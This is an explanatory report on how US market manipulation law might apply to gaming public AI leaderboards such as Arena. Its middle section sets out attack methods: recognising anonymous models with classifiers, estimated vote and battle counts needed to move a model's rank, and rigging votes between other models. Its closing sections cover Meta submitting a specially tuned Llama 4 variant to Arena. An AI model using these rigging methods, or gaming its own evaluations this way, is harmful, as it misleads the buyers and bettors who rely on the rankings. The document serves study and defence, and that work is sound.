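# Applying market manipulation law to the gaming of public AI leaderboards

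## How AI leaderboards rank models, and what manipulation law forbids

A public AI leaderboard ranks artificial intelligence models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots, by how well they perform. Some leaderboards report scores on fixed tests, while others collect votes from people who compare the models' answers. The best-known voting leaderboard is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023 and which has also been called Chatbot Arena, LMSYS and LMArena. A high rank brings a developer attention and customers, so people have looked for ways to raise a model's rank without improving the model, such as casting fake votes, or testing many private versions and publishing only the best score.

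Market manipulation law deals with a similar problem in finance, where traders have long found ways to move an asset's price without any change in its value. In the United States, the main statutes are the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, for shares and bonds, and the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, for futures and most other derivatives. Courts and regulators have had to decide when a price counts as artificial and what a trader must have intended for moving it to be an offence. Whether their answers carry over to leaderboards is partly a question of analogy, but also one of existing law, because regulated prediction markets now take bets on which model will top Arena's ranking.

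### From a vote to a score

A visitor to Arena starts a comparison, called a battle, by typing a prompt on any subject. The site draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists these as "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

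Arena asks voters to compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *Chatbot Arena*, reasoned that so many different people could hardly apply one grading standard, but that each of them could pick the better of two answers. Hiding the models' names also matters, because a voter who knew them could vote for a brand. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Votes from another mode, in which users choose the two models themselves, do not count.

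Some of the anonymous models are private variants, versions that a developer tests under a code name and may never release. Arena publishes a private variant's score only if the developer decides to release the model and it meets Arena's policy. The score then appears under the model's official name.

To turn votes into numbers, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of paired contests. It gives each AI model one number, the Arena score, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess ratings, which Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, apply to Arena, the formula is

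$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where the two R terms are the Arena scores of A and B. Equal scores give each side 50%. A gap of 100 points gives the stronger model 64%, and a gap of 400 points gives it 91%.

Scores at the top of the board are much closer than that. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) puts two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, first and second among text models on 24 November 2026, with scores of 1,539 and 1,528. Carbon's 11-point lead gives it an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−11/400)) ≈ 0.516, so it should win about 51.6% of battles between the two. That gap hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot, but it determines who gets a reward that depends on being first.

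The scores can't be observed directly, so Arena's software estimates them by finding the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. It fits every model's score at once, so an extra win over a strong opponent raises a score more than an extra win over a weak one. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 50 points to every score would change no prediction. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss under the extension in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), so the 51.6% above is strictly a share of points, with half a point for each tie.

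Before adopting Bradley–Terry, Arena rated models with the Elo system, which chess federations use to update a player's rating after each game. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits people because their skill changes. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, found that the ratings fluctuated too much. It also had a full record of the battles, and most models do not change after release. Bradley–Terry suits those conditions better because it ignores the order of the battles.

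The assumption that a model stays the same can still fail, because a company can alter a model without changing its name. LMSYS therefore began to rate dated versions separately when it made the switch. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that an average of the two had hidden. LMSYS was not sure whether voters preferred the earlier version or whether the gap had another cause, such as a change in the mix of voters and prompts between the periods when people voted on each version.

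Arena also chooses which models to pair against each other. Chiang and colleagues describe a sampling rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most, and a weighting step that corrects for the uneven sampling. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the company's later public code, which adds a further reweighting for models with few battles. Anyone can download that code and run it on the vote data the company has released, which lets outsiders check a ranking's arithmetic but not whether the votes were honest.

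### How certain a rank is

Arena estimates each model's score from a sample of votes and prints a margin of error beside it. The margin marks a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. It shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes would about halve it. On Arena's text board of 18 November 2026, the leading model scored 1,526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes. The runner-up scored 1,522 ± 5 on 20,779 votes, half the margin on nearly five times as many votes.

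Those two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the votes could not show which model was better. Arena deals with this by publishing two kinds of rank. The raw rank simply sorts models by score and allows no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places a model could hold once the margins come in:

- The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
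- The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end.

On 18 November, the leader's interval ran from 1,516 to 1,536. The second and third models' intervals overlapped it, with upper ends of 1,527 and 1,517, but the fourth model's ended at 1,513. The leader's rank spread was therefore 1 to 3. The second model's was also 1 to 3, and the third model's was 1 to 8. No other model's spread included first place, so the votes did not establish which of these three belonged there.

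Telling two closely matched models apart takes many votes. If two models met only each other and never tied, voters would have to judge about 3,800 battles before a true win rate of 51.6% could be distinguished from chance at the 95% confidence level. Until then, the raw ranking still puts one model first. A few points can swap first and second place without changing the evidence about the two models, which is one reason the top of the leaderboard is an attractive target for manipulation.

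### What the votes measure

People can prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that long answers with many headings, bold type and lists won more battles. Their correction, called style control, adds these features to the Bradley–Terry calculation as if each were a competitor with its own strength. The calculation then attributes part of a win to these features and only the rest to the model.

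They measured length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore scores 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. Length mattered most, and formatting much less. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

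Li and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis is observational and that some causes of a better answer also make it longer. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes more and is also more likely to be right, so the adjustment may take away credit the model earned.

Arena publishes boards with and without style control. On the default board for 22 November 2026, which drew on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models, Arena (2026) had Carbon at 1,527 and Argon at 1,520. The figures of 1,539 and 1,528 two days later most likely come from the board without style control, since the bets use that board. If so, one statistical setting changed Carbon's score by about 12 points, which is more than its lead over the next model. Anyone who calls a score distorted therefore has to say which of Arena's own scores it differs from.

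Chen and colleagues found a different kind of instability in 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters had grown harsher, apparently because better models had raised their expectations. Yet the stronger model of a pair still won the same share of the decisive votes in 2024. This supports Arena's choice of a relative measure, but an Arena score shows only how voters rank a model against its rivals, not whether its answers are good.

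### Tests with an answer key

Most AI benchmarks work differently from Arena. Chiang and colleagues classify benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or keep changing, and by whether a correct answer or a human preference decides the result. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, have fixed questions and known answers. Arena uses new questions and relies on human preferences because it has no answer key. Some benchmarks are mixed, such as programming contests where the problems are new each week but a program either passes the checks or fails them.

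Fixed tests are inexpensive, and anyone can repeat them. But once their questions are online, they end up in the text developers use to train new models, and a model can then score well because its training data included the answers. Researchers call this contamination. Fixed tests also become less useful as models approach full marks, and they are a poor measure of how models handle open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer.

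The usual way to game a test with an answer key is to obtain the questions or tune a model to them, and an examiner can expose this by setting new questions of the same difficulty. A voting board ranks models by users' opinions, so it has no answer key to check a score against. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which gives some outside check. But if a model's score jumps, the operator still has to work out whether the votes came from real users and whether the model that won them is the one being sold.

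### Who relies on the ranks, and who pays for Arena

Buyers use leaderboards to choose among dozens of models that they don't have time to test. Hemmadi (2025), in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models*, calls Arena a go-to resource for developers who build products on language models. AI companies cite their ranks when they announce a model, and reporters repeat those ranks.

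Investors also have reason to watch the board. Hemmadi notes that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek began climbing it a few days before their performance set off a fall in stock markets in January 2025. The board therefore carried market-relevant news before stocks fell, though this does not show that anyone traded on the ranking.

According to Zhang in *LMArena*, Arena began as a side project of Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, then doctoral students at Berkeley, who worked with the computer science professor Ion Stoica. University funds, volunteers and sponsors, including venture capital firms, supported it for two years. In April 2025 the founders set up a company, Arena Intelligence, which raised $100 million from investors the next month. It earns its income by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and AI laboratories. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic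 and Meta among its main customers and says they use it partly for confidential testing of unreleased models.

The companies that Arena ranks help pay for it. Stock exchanges also charge fees to the companies whose shares they list, but a regulator oversees the exchanges and a detailed statute sets out what their users may not do.

### When moving a price is an offence

People who study manipulation outside finance have not agreed on what it is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which is about AI that influences its users, identifies four ingredients in existing definitions: an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, concealment, and harm. Writers differ over which are essential. Some require a deliberate plan to manipulate, while others also accept recklessness about the means used to pursue some goal. US financial law has provisions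 reflecting versions of each position.

The Commodity Exchange Act forbids manipulating the price of a commodity, a futures contract or a swap, but Congress never defined the word. (A futures contract fixes a price now for delivery or payment later, and a swap is an agreement to exchange payments that depend on some rate, price or event.) The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, and the courts have filled the gap with a four-part test. Its usual statement comes from the CFTC's decision in *In re Cox* (1987). The accuser must prove that

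1. the accused had the ability to influence market prices;
2. an artificial price existed;
3. the accused caused it; and
4. the accused specifically intended to cause it.

An artificial price is one that does not reflect legitimate forces of supply and demand, a phrase over which courts have argued at length. The classic case is a corner. A trader buys most of the wheat in the warehouses from which sellers must deliver, and also holds futures contracts that oblige those sellers to deliver still more. When the contracts fall due, the sellers can get wheat only from the trader, at whatever price the trader names. Controlling the wheat gives the trader the ability to raise the price, and the price is artificial because it reflects that control rather than the size of the harvest. If a drought had struck in the same month, the trader's lawyers would argue that the drought had caused the rise.

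Specific intent is usually the hardest element to prove. The accuser must show that the trader acted in order to produce a price that supply and demand would not have produced. Knowing that an order will move the price is not enough, because every large order moves the price a little and every large trader knows it. A test based on knowledge alone would treat a baker who bought a year's flour in one morning as a manipulator.

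A trader can corner a market without lying, by buying every bushel openly and under their own name. The four-part test therefore covers some conduct that fraud law would miss, but it puts a heavy burden of proof on the accuser. Attempted manipulation is easier to prove, because the accuser must show intent to manipulate and some act in pursuit of it, but not that the price became artificial.

The prohibition appears twice in the statute. The CFTC can bring civil cases under Section 6(c)(3). Section 9(a)(2) makes manipulation and attempted manipulation a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Section 9(a)(2) also covers anyone who knowingly sends out false or misleading reports of market information that tend to affect a commodity's price.

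### Rules built on fraud

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets in shares and bonds, relies more on Rule 10b-5, a rule against deception that it adopted in 1942 under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. The rule forbids three things: any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud"; untrue statements of a material fact, along with omissions that make other statements misleading; and any act or course of business that operates as a fraud or deceit on any person. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. All three prohibitions apply only "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security".

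The SEC must prove scienter, a guilty state of mind, but need not prove that a price became artificial. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that carelessness is not enough and left open whether recklessness is. Federal appeals courts have since accepted recklessness, though they describe it as close to knowledge.

Commodities law had no close equivalent until 2010. The CFTC had seldom won a contested case under the four-part test, and that year, in the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress rewrote section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act, modeling it on section 10(b). In 2011 the CFTC adopted Rule 180.1, which repeats the three parts of Rule 10b-5 with small changes. The rule applies to anyone who acts "intentionally or recklessly" in connection with a swap, a sale of a commodity in interstate commerce, or a futures contract on a registered exchange. It covers attempts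 as well as completed acts.

The fourth part of Rule 180.1 forbids passing on false, misleading or inaccurate market information that tends to affect a commodity's price, if the sender knows it is false or recklessly disregards that fact. A person who sends wrong figures to a price-reporting service by honest mistake does not break the rule. The rule also does not require people to tell other traders what they know, unless silence would make an earlier statement misleading.

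When the CFTC adopted the rule, it declined to make an effect on prices part of the offence. It defined recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. The main provisions compare as follows.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind | Must a price be artificial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, sections 6(c)(3) and 9(a)(2) | Manipulating the price of a commodity, future or swap | Specific intent | Yes, except for an attempt |
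| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Fraud or a deceptive device connected with a commodity, future or swap | Intent or recklessness | No |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that moves a security's price or creates active trading | Purpose of inducing others to buy or sell | No |
| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Fraud or a deceptive device connected with a security | Intent; appeals courts also accept recklessness | No |

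A trader who pushes up a share price violates section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act only if the purpose was to get others to trade. Section 9(a)(2) of the Commodity Exchange Act has no such condition.

### Four forbidden trading practices

Some ways of trading are so closely tied to deception that lawmakers and regulators have singled them out. The accuser then has less to prove, mainly that the trades fit the description and that the trader had the required purpose.

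A wash trade is a trade with no real change of ownership or risk, made to give a false appearance of activity. If a trader sells 1,000 shares from one of her accounts to another, she still owns the same shares, but the public record shows a sale of 1,000 shares.

Matched orders create the same appearance with two people, who agree in advance to enter a buy order and a sell order of the same size, at the same price and time. For example, one friend offers 1,000 shares at 20 dollars just as the other bids for 1,000 at that price, and they trade the shares back in the afternoon.

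Spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. For example, a trader who wants to sell ten gold contracts enters bids for 500 a little below the market price. Other traders mistake the bids for real demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer then sells the ten contracts and cancels the bids for 500.

Marking the close means trading in the last moments of a session to move the closing price. For example, a fund might hold a million shares that it must value at the close. In the final two minutes it buys a few thousand more, lifts the price from 20 dollars to 20.40, and reports a gain of 400,000 dollars. The fund may well lose money on the late purchases, but it profits because the closing price sets the value of the shares it already held. A regulator who looked only at the last trades would miss the motive.

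Section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act forbids wash trades and matched orders meant to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading. The act does not forbid spoofing or marking the close by name, so the SEC pursues them under section 9(a)(2) and Rule 10b-5. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the Supreme Court gave wash sales, matched orders and rigged prices as examples of manipulation under section 10(b).

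Section 4c(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act is more explicit. It bans wash sales, accommodation trades (prearranged trades that one party enters to help another, including most matched orders), fictitious sales, and any transaction used to record a price that is not "true and bona fide". Since 2010 it has also banned spoofing by name and conduct that shows "intentional or reckless disregard for the orderly execution of transactions" during the closing period. The closing-period ban covers many cases of marking the close. None of these bans requires proof that the trader made the price artificial.

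### Securities or commodities

Which of the two bodies of law applies depends on what people are trading. Securities law covers shares, bonds and similar investments. It could apply if a listed company misled its shareholders about its model's rank, because Rule 10b-5 covers false statements that affect people who buy and sell the company's shares. The rank itself is not a security, and casting fake votes on a website does not involve buying or selling one.

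Commodities law covers more than wheat, cotton and other farm goods. The statute's definition of a commodity also includes services, rights and interests on which people trade futures. Its definition of a swap includes contracts whose payments depend on whether an event with economic consequences occurs. On this basis, the CFTC claims authority over event contracts, the yes-or-no contracts that prediction markets sell. For a contract about which model leads Arena's text board, the board is the settlement source, the page used to determine who gets paid.

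The Commodity Exchange Act is therefore the main law that applies to the leaderboard question. It protects prices themselves and does not require that anyone was lured into trading. Its provisions on false reports also apply to people who publish information but never trade. The CFTC has used these provisions against banks that submitted false figures for LIBOR, a reference rate that determined payments on loans and derivatives worldwide.

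## Rigged votes on crowd-sourced leaderboards

To rig Arena's ranking, a person has to favour one model repeatedly, regardless of how good its answers are. Arena makes this harder by hiding the models' names and choosing the pairs itself. In early 2025, two research teams measured how much protection this gives. Both worked on copies of Arena's past votes and cast no rigged votes on the live site.

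### Recognising an anonymous model

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr et al., 2025) first examines the hiding of model names from voters. Its co-authors include Angelopoulos, Chiang and Stoica of Arena, so the study is partly an operator's report on its own weaknesses.

The crudest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask it who it is. This worked more than 90% of the time for every model tested. But most models gave only a family name such as "Llama", and Arena already discarded votes from battles in which an answer named its model.

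The team then tried to recognise models by their style. For each prompt, they collected 50 answers from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into groups) to separate one target model's answers from the rest. Half of the test answers came from the target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using length alone, the classifier was right 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Using which words appeared and how often, it was right 92% to 96% of the time on ordinary English prompts. On the prompts that best separated the models, it was right more than 95% of the time for most models.

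Min and colleagues took on the harder task of identifying which of 25 models wrote a single answer. Their classifier's first guess was right about 79% of the time. They also tested it on 360 answers that three models gave through Arena's own site, and it recognised 328. Hiding the names is therefore weak protection against someone who prepares a classifier in advance.

### What a place on the board costs

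Huang and colleagues next replayed Arena's voting history of about 1.7 million votes, adding a simulated attacker who recognised the target 95% of the time. When the target seemed to be in the pair, the attacker voted for it, or against it to push it down, and otherwise left without voting. The simulation recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles. The results for five of the moves it tested are below.

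| Simulated move | Votes cast | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd place up to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd place up to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th place up to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place up to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The vote and battle counts differ so much because models are drawn at random. On a board of 129 models, any one model appears in about one battle in 65, and the attacker has to go through the others to reach it. The study's figure of roughly a thousand votes therefore requires tens of thousands of battles. The vote figure may also be too low. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would raise false alarms in at least 2,000 of the 45,000 battles needed to lift the runner-up, and the count of 696 votes seems to leave those out.

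Moving a model one place within the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes. The number depends on the gap to the next model and on how many votes the model already has, because new votes shift a long record less. The third-place model, which had 77,509 votes to the leader's 14,514, was the hardest of the five to push down. A newly released model is probably the easiest to move, because it has few votes and Arena selects it for comparisons more often. The leader on 18 November 2026 was a new model with 4,273 votes.

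Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking an undefended site would cost $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. But Arena already had bot detection and limits on how often a user could vote, and it added further checks after the team reported the problem in August 2024. They estimate that another possible check, refusing previously used prompts, would cost an attacker about $2.20 per battle. At that rate, the 45,000 battles that took the runner-up to first place would cost about $99,000. However, this estimate assumes that each new prompt needs a new classifier, and Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it had not been trained on.

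### Votes between other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears gets few chances to vote. Min and colleagues, writing when Arena listed more than 190 models, put the target's share of battles at about 1%. Their attacker instead votes in every battle, including those between two other models, and picks whichever result helps the target most.

This works because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together. The fitted scores have to reproduce each model's overall record, so for every model *i*

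$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,P(i \text{ beats } j) = w_i$$

where *n* is the number of battles between models *i* and *j*, and *w* is the number that model *i* has won, with a tie as half a win. Each equation contains the scores of all of *i*'s opponents. If one opponent's score changes, the others have to adjust until every equation holds again.

Suppose a target T and a rival A have split 100 battles evenly, and each has beaten a weaker model B in 75 battles out of 100. T and A have equal scores. Someone then adds ten votes for B over A. A's record against B becomes 75 wins in 110, so A's score must fall relative to B's. T has no new battles, but its even record against A now counts for less because A looks weaker, and its wins over B count for more because B looks stronger. Solving the three equations puts T about 17 points above A.

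Min and colleagues tested the idea on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. They count every battle the attacker enters as a vote, so their totals correspond to the right-hand column of the table above. With 20,000 votes, rigging only the target's battles raised the target about four places on average, and rigging every battle raised it about ten. The six target models started from around 92nd place on average. In a further test where the simulation never drew the target, rigging every battle still raised it five or six places, while voting only in the target's battles had no effect.

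The attack also worked under less favourable conditions. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six. Adding 100,000 votes from honest users reduced the gain by about one place. None of the defences the team tried removed the effect completely.

In Min and colleagues' results, the first 5,000 votes raised a model about five places on average, or one place per 1,000 votes, although they describe the number needed as only hundreds. Hundreds may be enough to gain one place in the crowded middle of the board, because the first votes brought the quickest gains. Climbing is harder near the top. Rigging every battle raised 22 other models, many of them near the top, by only about two places on average. One version of the strategy moved GPT-4o from third to second, but GPT-4o mini stayed fourth under both versions,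 and no model reached first place. For someone betting on first place, Huang and colleagues' figure of 45,000 battles is more informative than the figure of a few hundred votes.

### How large a lead is safe

Arena's margins of error don't reveal rigging because they are calculated as if every vote were genuine. More votes make the margins narrower, so forged votes can make a false ranking look more certain. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, replayed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that, with a few hundred rigged votes, standard confidence intervals confirmed wrong orderings.

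They propose printing, beside each claim that one model leads another, the number of forged votes the claim can withstand. That number was about 2,000 for clearly separated models. When their method checked all pairs of models at once, it could not confirm a lead for either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the other. A model that wins 516 of 1,000 battles against a rival has 32 more wins than losses, so 32 forged losses wipe out its head-to-head lead. Carbon's 11-point lead over Argon in November 2026 implied the same win rate. Changing Arena's ranking would take a different number of forged votes, because the ranking also uses each model's battles with all the other models.

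A close ranking can change without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a few votes is sometimes enough to reorder the top models. The same was true of voting leaderboards for image understanding, web design, search and longer conversations.

Careless voters can also distort rankings. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025), which extends the research on recognising models to image generators, cites work by Zhao and colleagues on a smaller log of 55,000 votes. They found that a 10% share of hostile or low-quality votes could shift a model by up to five places. This makes manipulation law harder to apply, because a distorted rank does not show that someone meant to distort it. The evidence of intent has to come from the voters' conduct.

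### The Reddit claim

In early 2025 a Reddit user wrote that they had rigged votes on the real Arena, as the researchers had done in simulation. They said they had made money by doing this to win bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people could bet on which company's model would top the leaderboard.

Polymarket offered such bets. On 3 January, its odds for the top model at the end of that month were 83% for Google's Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT (Mousterou 2025). Each winning contract pays a dollar, so someone able to put ChatGPT first could have bought 10,000 contracts on it for about $1,300 and collected $10,000. It is not known whether the Reddit user held this position.

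The post was removed at Arena's request, and only other people's comments on it survive. One commenter put the user's profit at $15,000 from two markets, and another put it at $10,000. The user also argued that others must be rigging votes, "especially companies like Google". An account in the name of Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, replied that Google does not do this, that it would defeat the purpose of Arena, and that he could not speak for anyone else. The denial comes from an interested party, but the user offered only suspicion against Google.

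Commenters quoted Arena as replying that a Python script would not be enough to beat its protections, and that attackers might not notice the site filtering out their votes. Arena also promised a test to show that this kind of attack fails. Several unconvinced commenters pointed out that Arena had described its defences in general but had not said that it had found and blocked these votes, although the user had given enough detail to trace them. One compared Arena to organisations that deny a hack by listing their security measures. Another thought the post should have stayed up even if the user was wrong.

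The doubts are fair, but they do not show that the attack worked. If Arena silently discarded the votes, the user would still have seen each vote accepted and the models' names revealed afterwards, just as a successful attacker would. Proof of the winnings would not show that the attack worked either, because the favoured model might have come first anyway.

People could bet on Arena's ranking, a user claimed to have rigged it for profit, and Arena disputed the claim. Nobody has shown publicly that the votes counted, that they changed the ranking or that the user made the claimed profit. Arena could test the first two points by calculating the scores with and without the suspect votes, whereas investigators of a suspicious share price cannot rerun the market without the suspect trades. But the test depends on records that Arena holds, and on Arena's willingness to identify the accounts. Arena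 stated in a note to Huang and colleagues' paper, first released in January 2025, that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

### A false number one on Spotify

No confirmed case of coordinated vote-rigging on Arena or a similar AI leaderboard appears to have become public by early December 2026. In the post *will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, Castle, which sells bot protection, looks for real examples of bettors distorting online rankings, but for Arena it cites only the two simulation studies. Castle has a commercial reason to find such attacks, so its failure to name one is some evidence that none had happened, although an undetected attack would leave no case to cite.

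The nearest parallel comes from music. In June 2026 "Earrings", a song by Malcolm Todd, jumped to the top of Spotify's daily US chart. Kalshi, another large prediction market, was taking bets on whether Todd would have a number one there before the end of the month, and traders had put the chance at roughly 2.5%. According to The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket after a song's chart run* (2026), Spotify then removed about 500,000 streams, which moved the song from first place to fourth. It also told Kalshi and Polymarket to take down its logo and make clear that they were not its partners.

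Caleb Davies, a frequent bettor on such markets, had raised the alarm. He calculated that the song had a 1 in 77 octillion chance of reaching the top at random. That is evidence against luck, but it does not identify who ran the bots. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) blames bettors in its headline and finds no sign that Todd or his label was involved. Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams* more cautiously calls the bettors' role an unconfirmed accusation that Kalshi was investigating. Spotify's decision establishes that the streams were fake, but the motive is still only inferred from the timing of the bets.

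Kalshi paid out on the original chart before Spotify corrected it. According to Castle, people who bet on the song could have made about 20 times their stake. Fake activity therefore only has to go uncorrected until the bet settles, even if the platform later catches all of it. Bets on Arena's leaderboard can create the same kind of deadline. One Polymarket contract pays out on the company whose model tops the text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026.

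A bettor would still find Arena harder to manipulate than a music chart. Someone faking streams can choose which song to play, but a fake voter on Arena can't choose which two models the site shows and has to work out what they are.

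## How AI companies have raised their own rankings

A company can raise its rank on Arena without forging votes, by choosing which version of its model voters see and by testing many versions before committing to one. Companies have done both, mostly within Arena's rules, and nobody has shown that any of the votes they won were fake.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two language models that anyone could download. In the launch announcement, which the developer Simon Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, Meta praised Maverick's performance for its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Meta second on the leaderboard.

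The experimental version that Meta entered on Arena differed from the model people could download. Its name there, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta's announcement both hinted at this, but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta did not tell readers the score belonged to a different model. Users worked it out from the model's answers. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a commentary written at the launch, many people had noticed that Llama 4 behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended settings.

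Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Li and colleagues had found that length and formatting win votes. A reviewer who read the battles for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that users kept preferring answers that were wordy and often wrong, though this is one reader's impression.

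Arena wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the downloadable version of Maverick to the leaderboard and promised to revise its policies. Arena did not accuse Meta of breaking a written rule, and heise online found that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

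The downloadable Maverick ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A few weeks after the launch, it ranked 35th. Developers who picked this free model because of its apparent rank were the most likely to have been misled.

Zuckerberg told Patel that many benchmarks are easy to game. In a passage Willison quotes, he said his team had found it "relatively easy" to produce a Maverick variant that ranked near the top of Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning. He meant this as a warning about leaderboards, but it is also Meta's plainest public statement that the tuning was meant to raise the model's Arena ranking.

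Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in an interview with the *Financial Times* in January 2026. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Meta's staff had improved the scores by entering different models in different tests. This is weaker than the confirmation claimed in the headline, because his knowledge was probably second-hand. He had recently said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was also leaving to start a company built on the view that such models are a dead end. The remarks in the Slashdot report do not name the tests, and he may have meant only what was already public.

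LeCun also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Meta's next model, Muse Spark, was its first in a year, and *Life After Llama* describes it as closed, meaning that outsiders cannot download it. Nobody has shown that the Arena episode caused the move to a closed model. But the move makes a similar mismatch harder to catch, because users noticed the first one by running the released Maverick themselves.

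### Counting the private variants

Meta had tested many other versions before it settled on that one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) present the evidence in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study because Cohere had noticed that Arena showed voters its open model Aya Expanse, entered in October 2024, less often than the models of larger companies. When Cohere asked why, it learned that some companies were privately testing several variants at once.

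The team combined about two million battles with snapshots of the public leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They could not see private tests in this data, because Arena appears to remove them before releasing data. So the team wrote a script that ran about 150 battles a day on the site from January to March 2025 and asked each anonymous model what it was and who had trained it. Arena discards such battles, so they should not have affected the ranking.

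The script collected 5,864 battles. The team used the answers to attribute 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate board for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. The team found no private variants from academic laboratories.

Models do not always identify themselves correctly. Several identified themselves as ChatGPT, but the team attributed them to Arena because their code names matched one of Arena's research projects. Seven of Meta's 27 variants, code-named "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", gave only one to four usable answers each. The count of 27 is therefore an estimate, although Arena did not challenge it in its reply. The script may also have missed some variants. It found six from Cohere, while Arena says it tested nine, over a period that ran a few weeks longer.

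Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena, as the company was then called, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It added that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The reply weakens the charge of secrecy, but LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing text had not made this clear.

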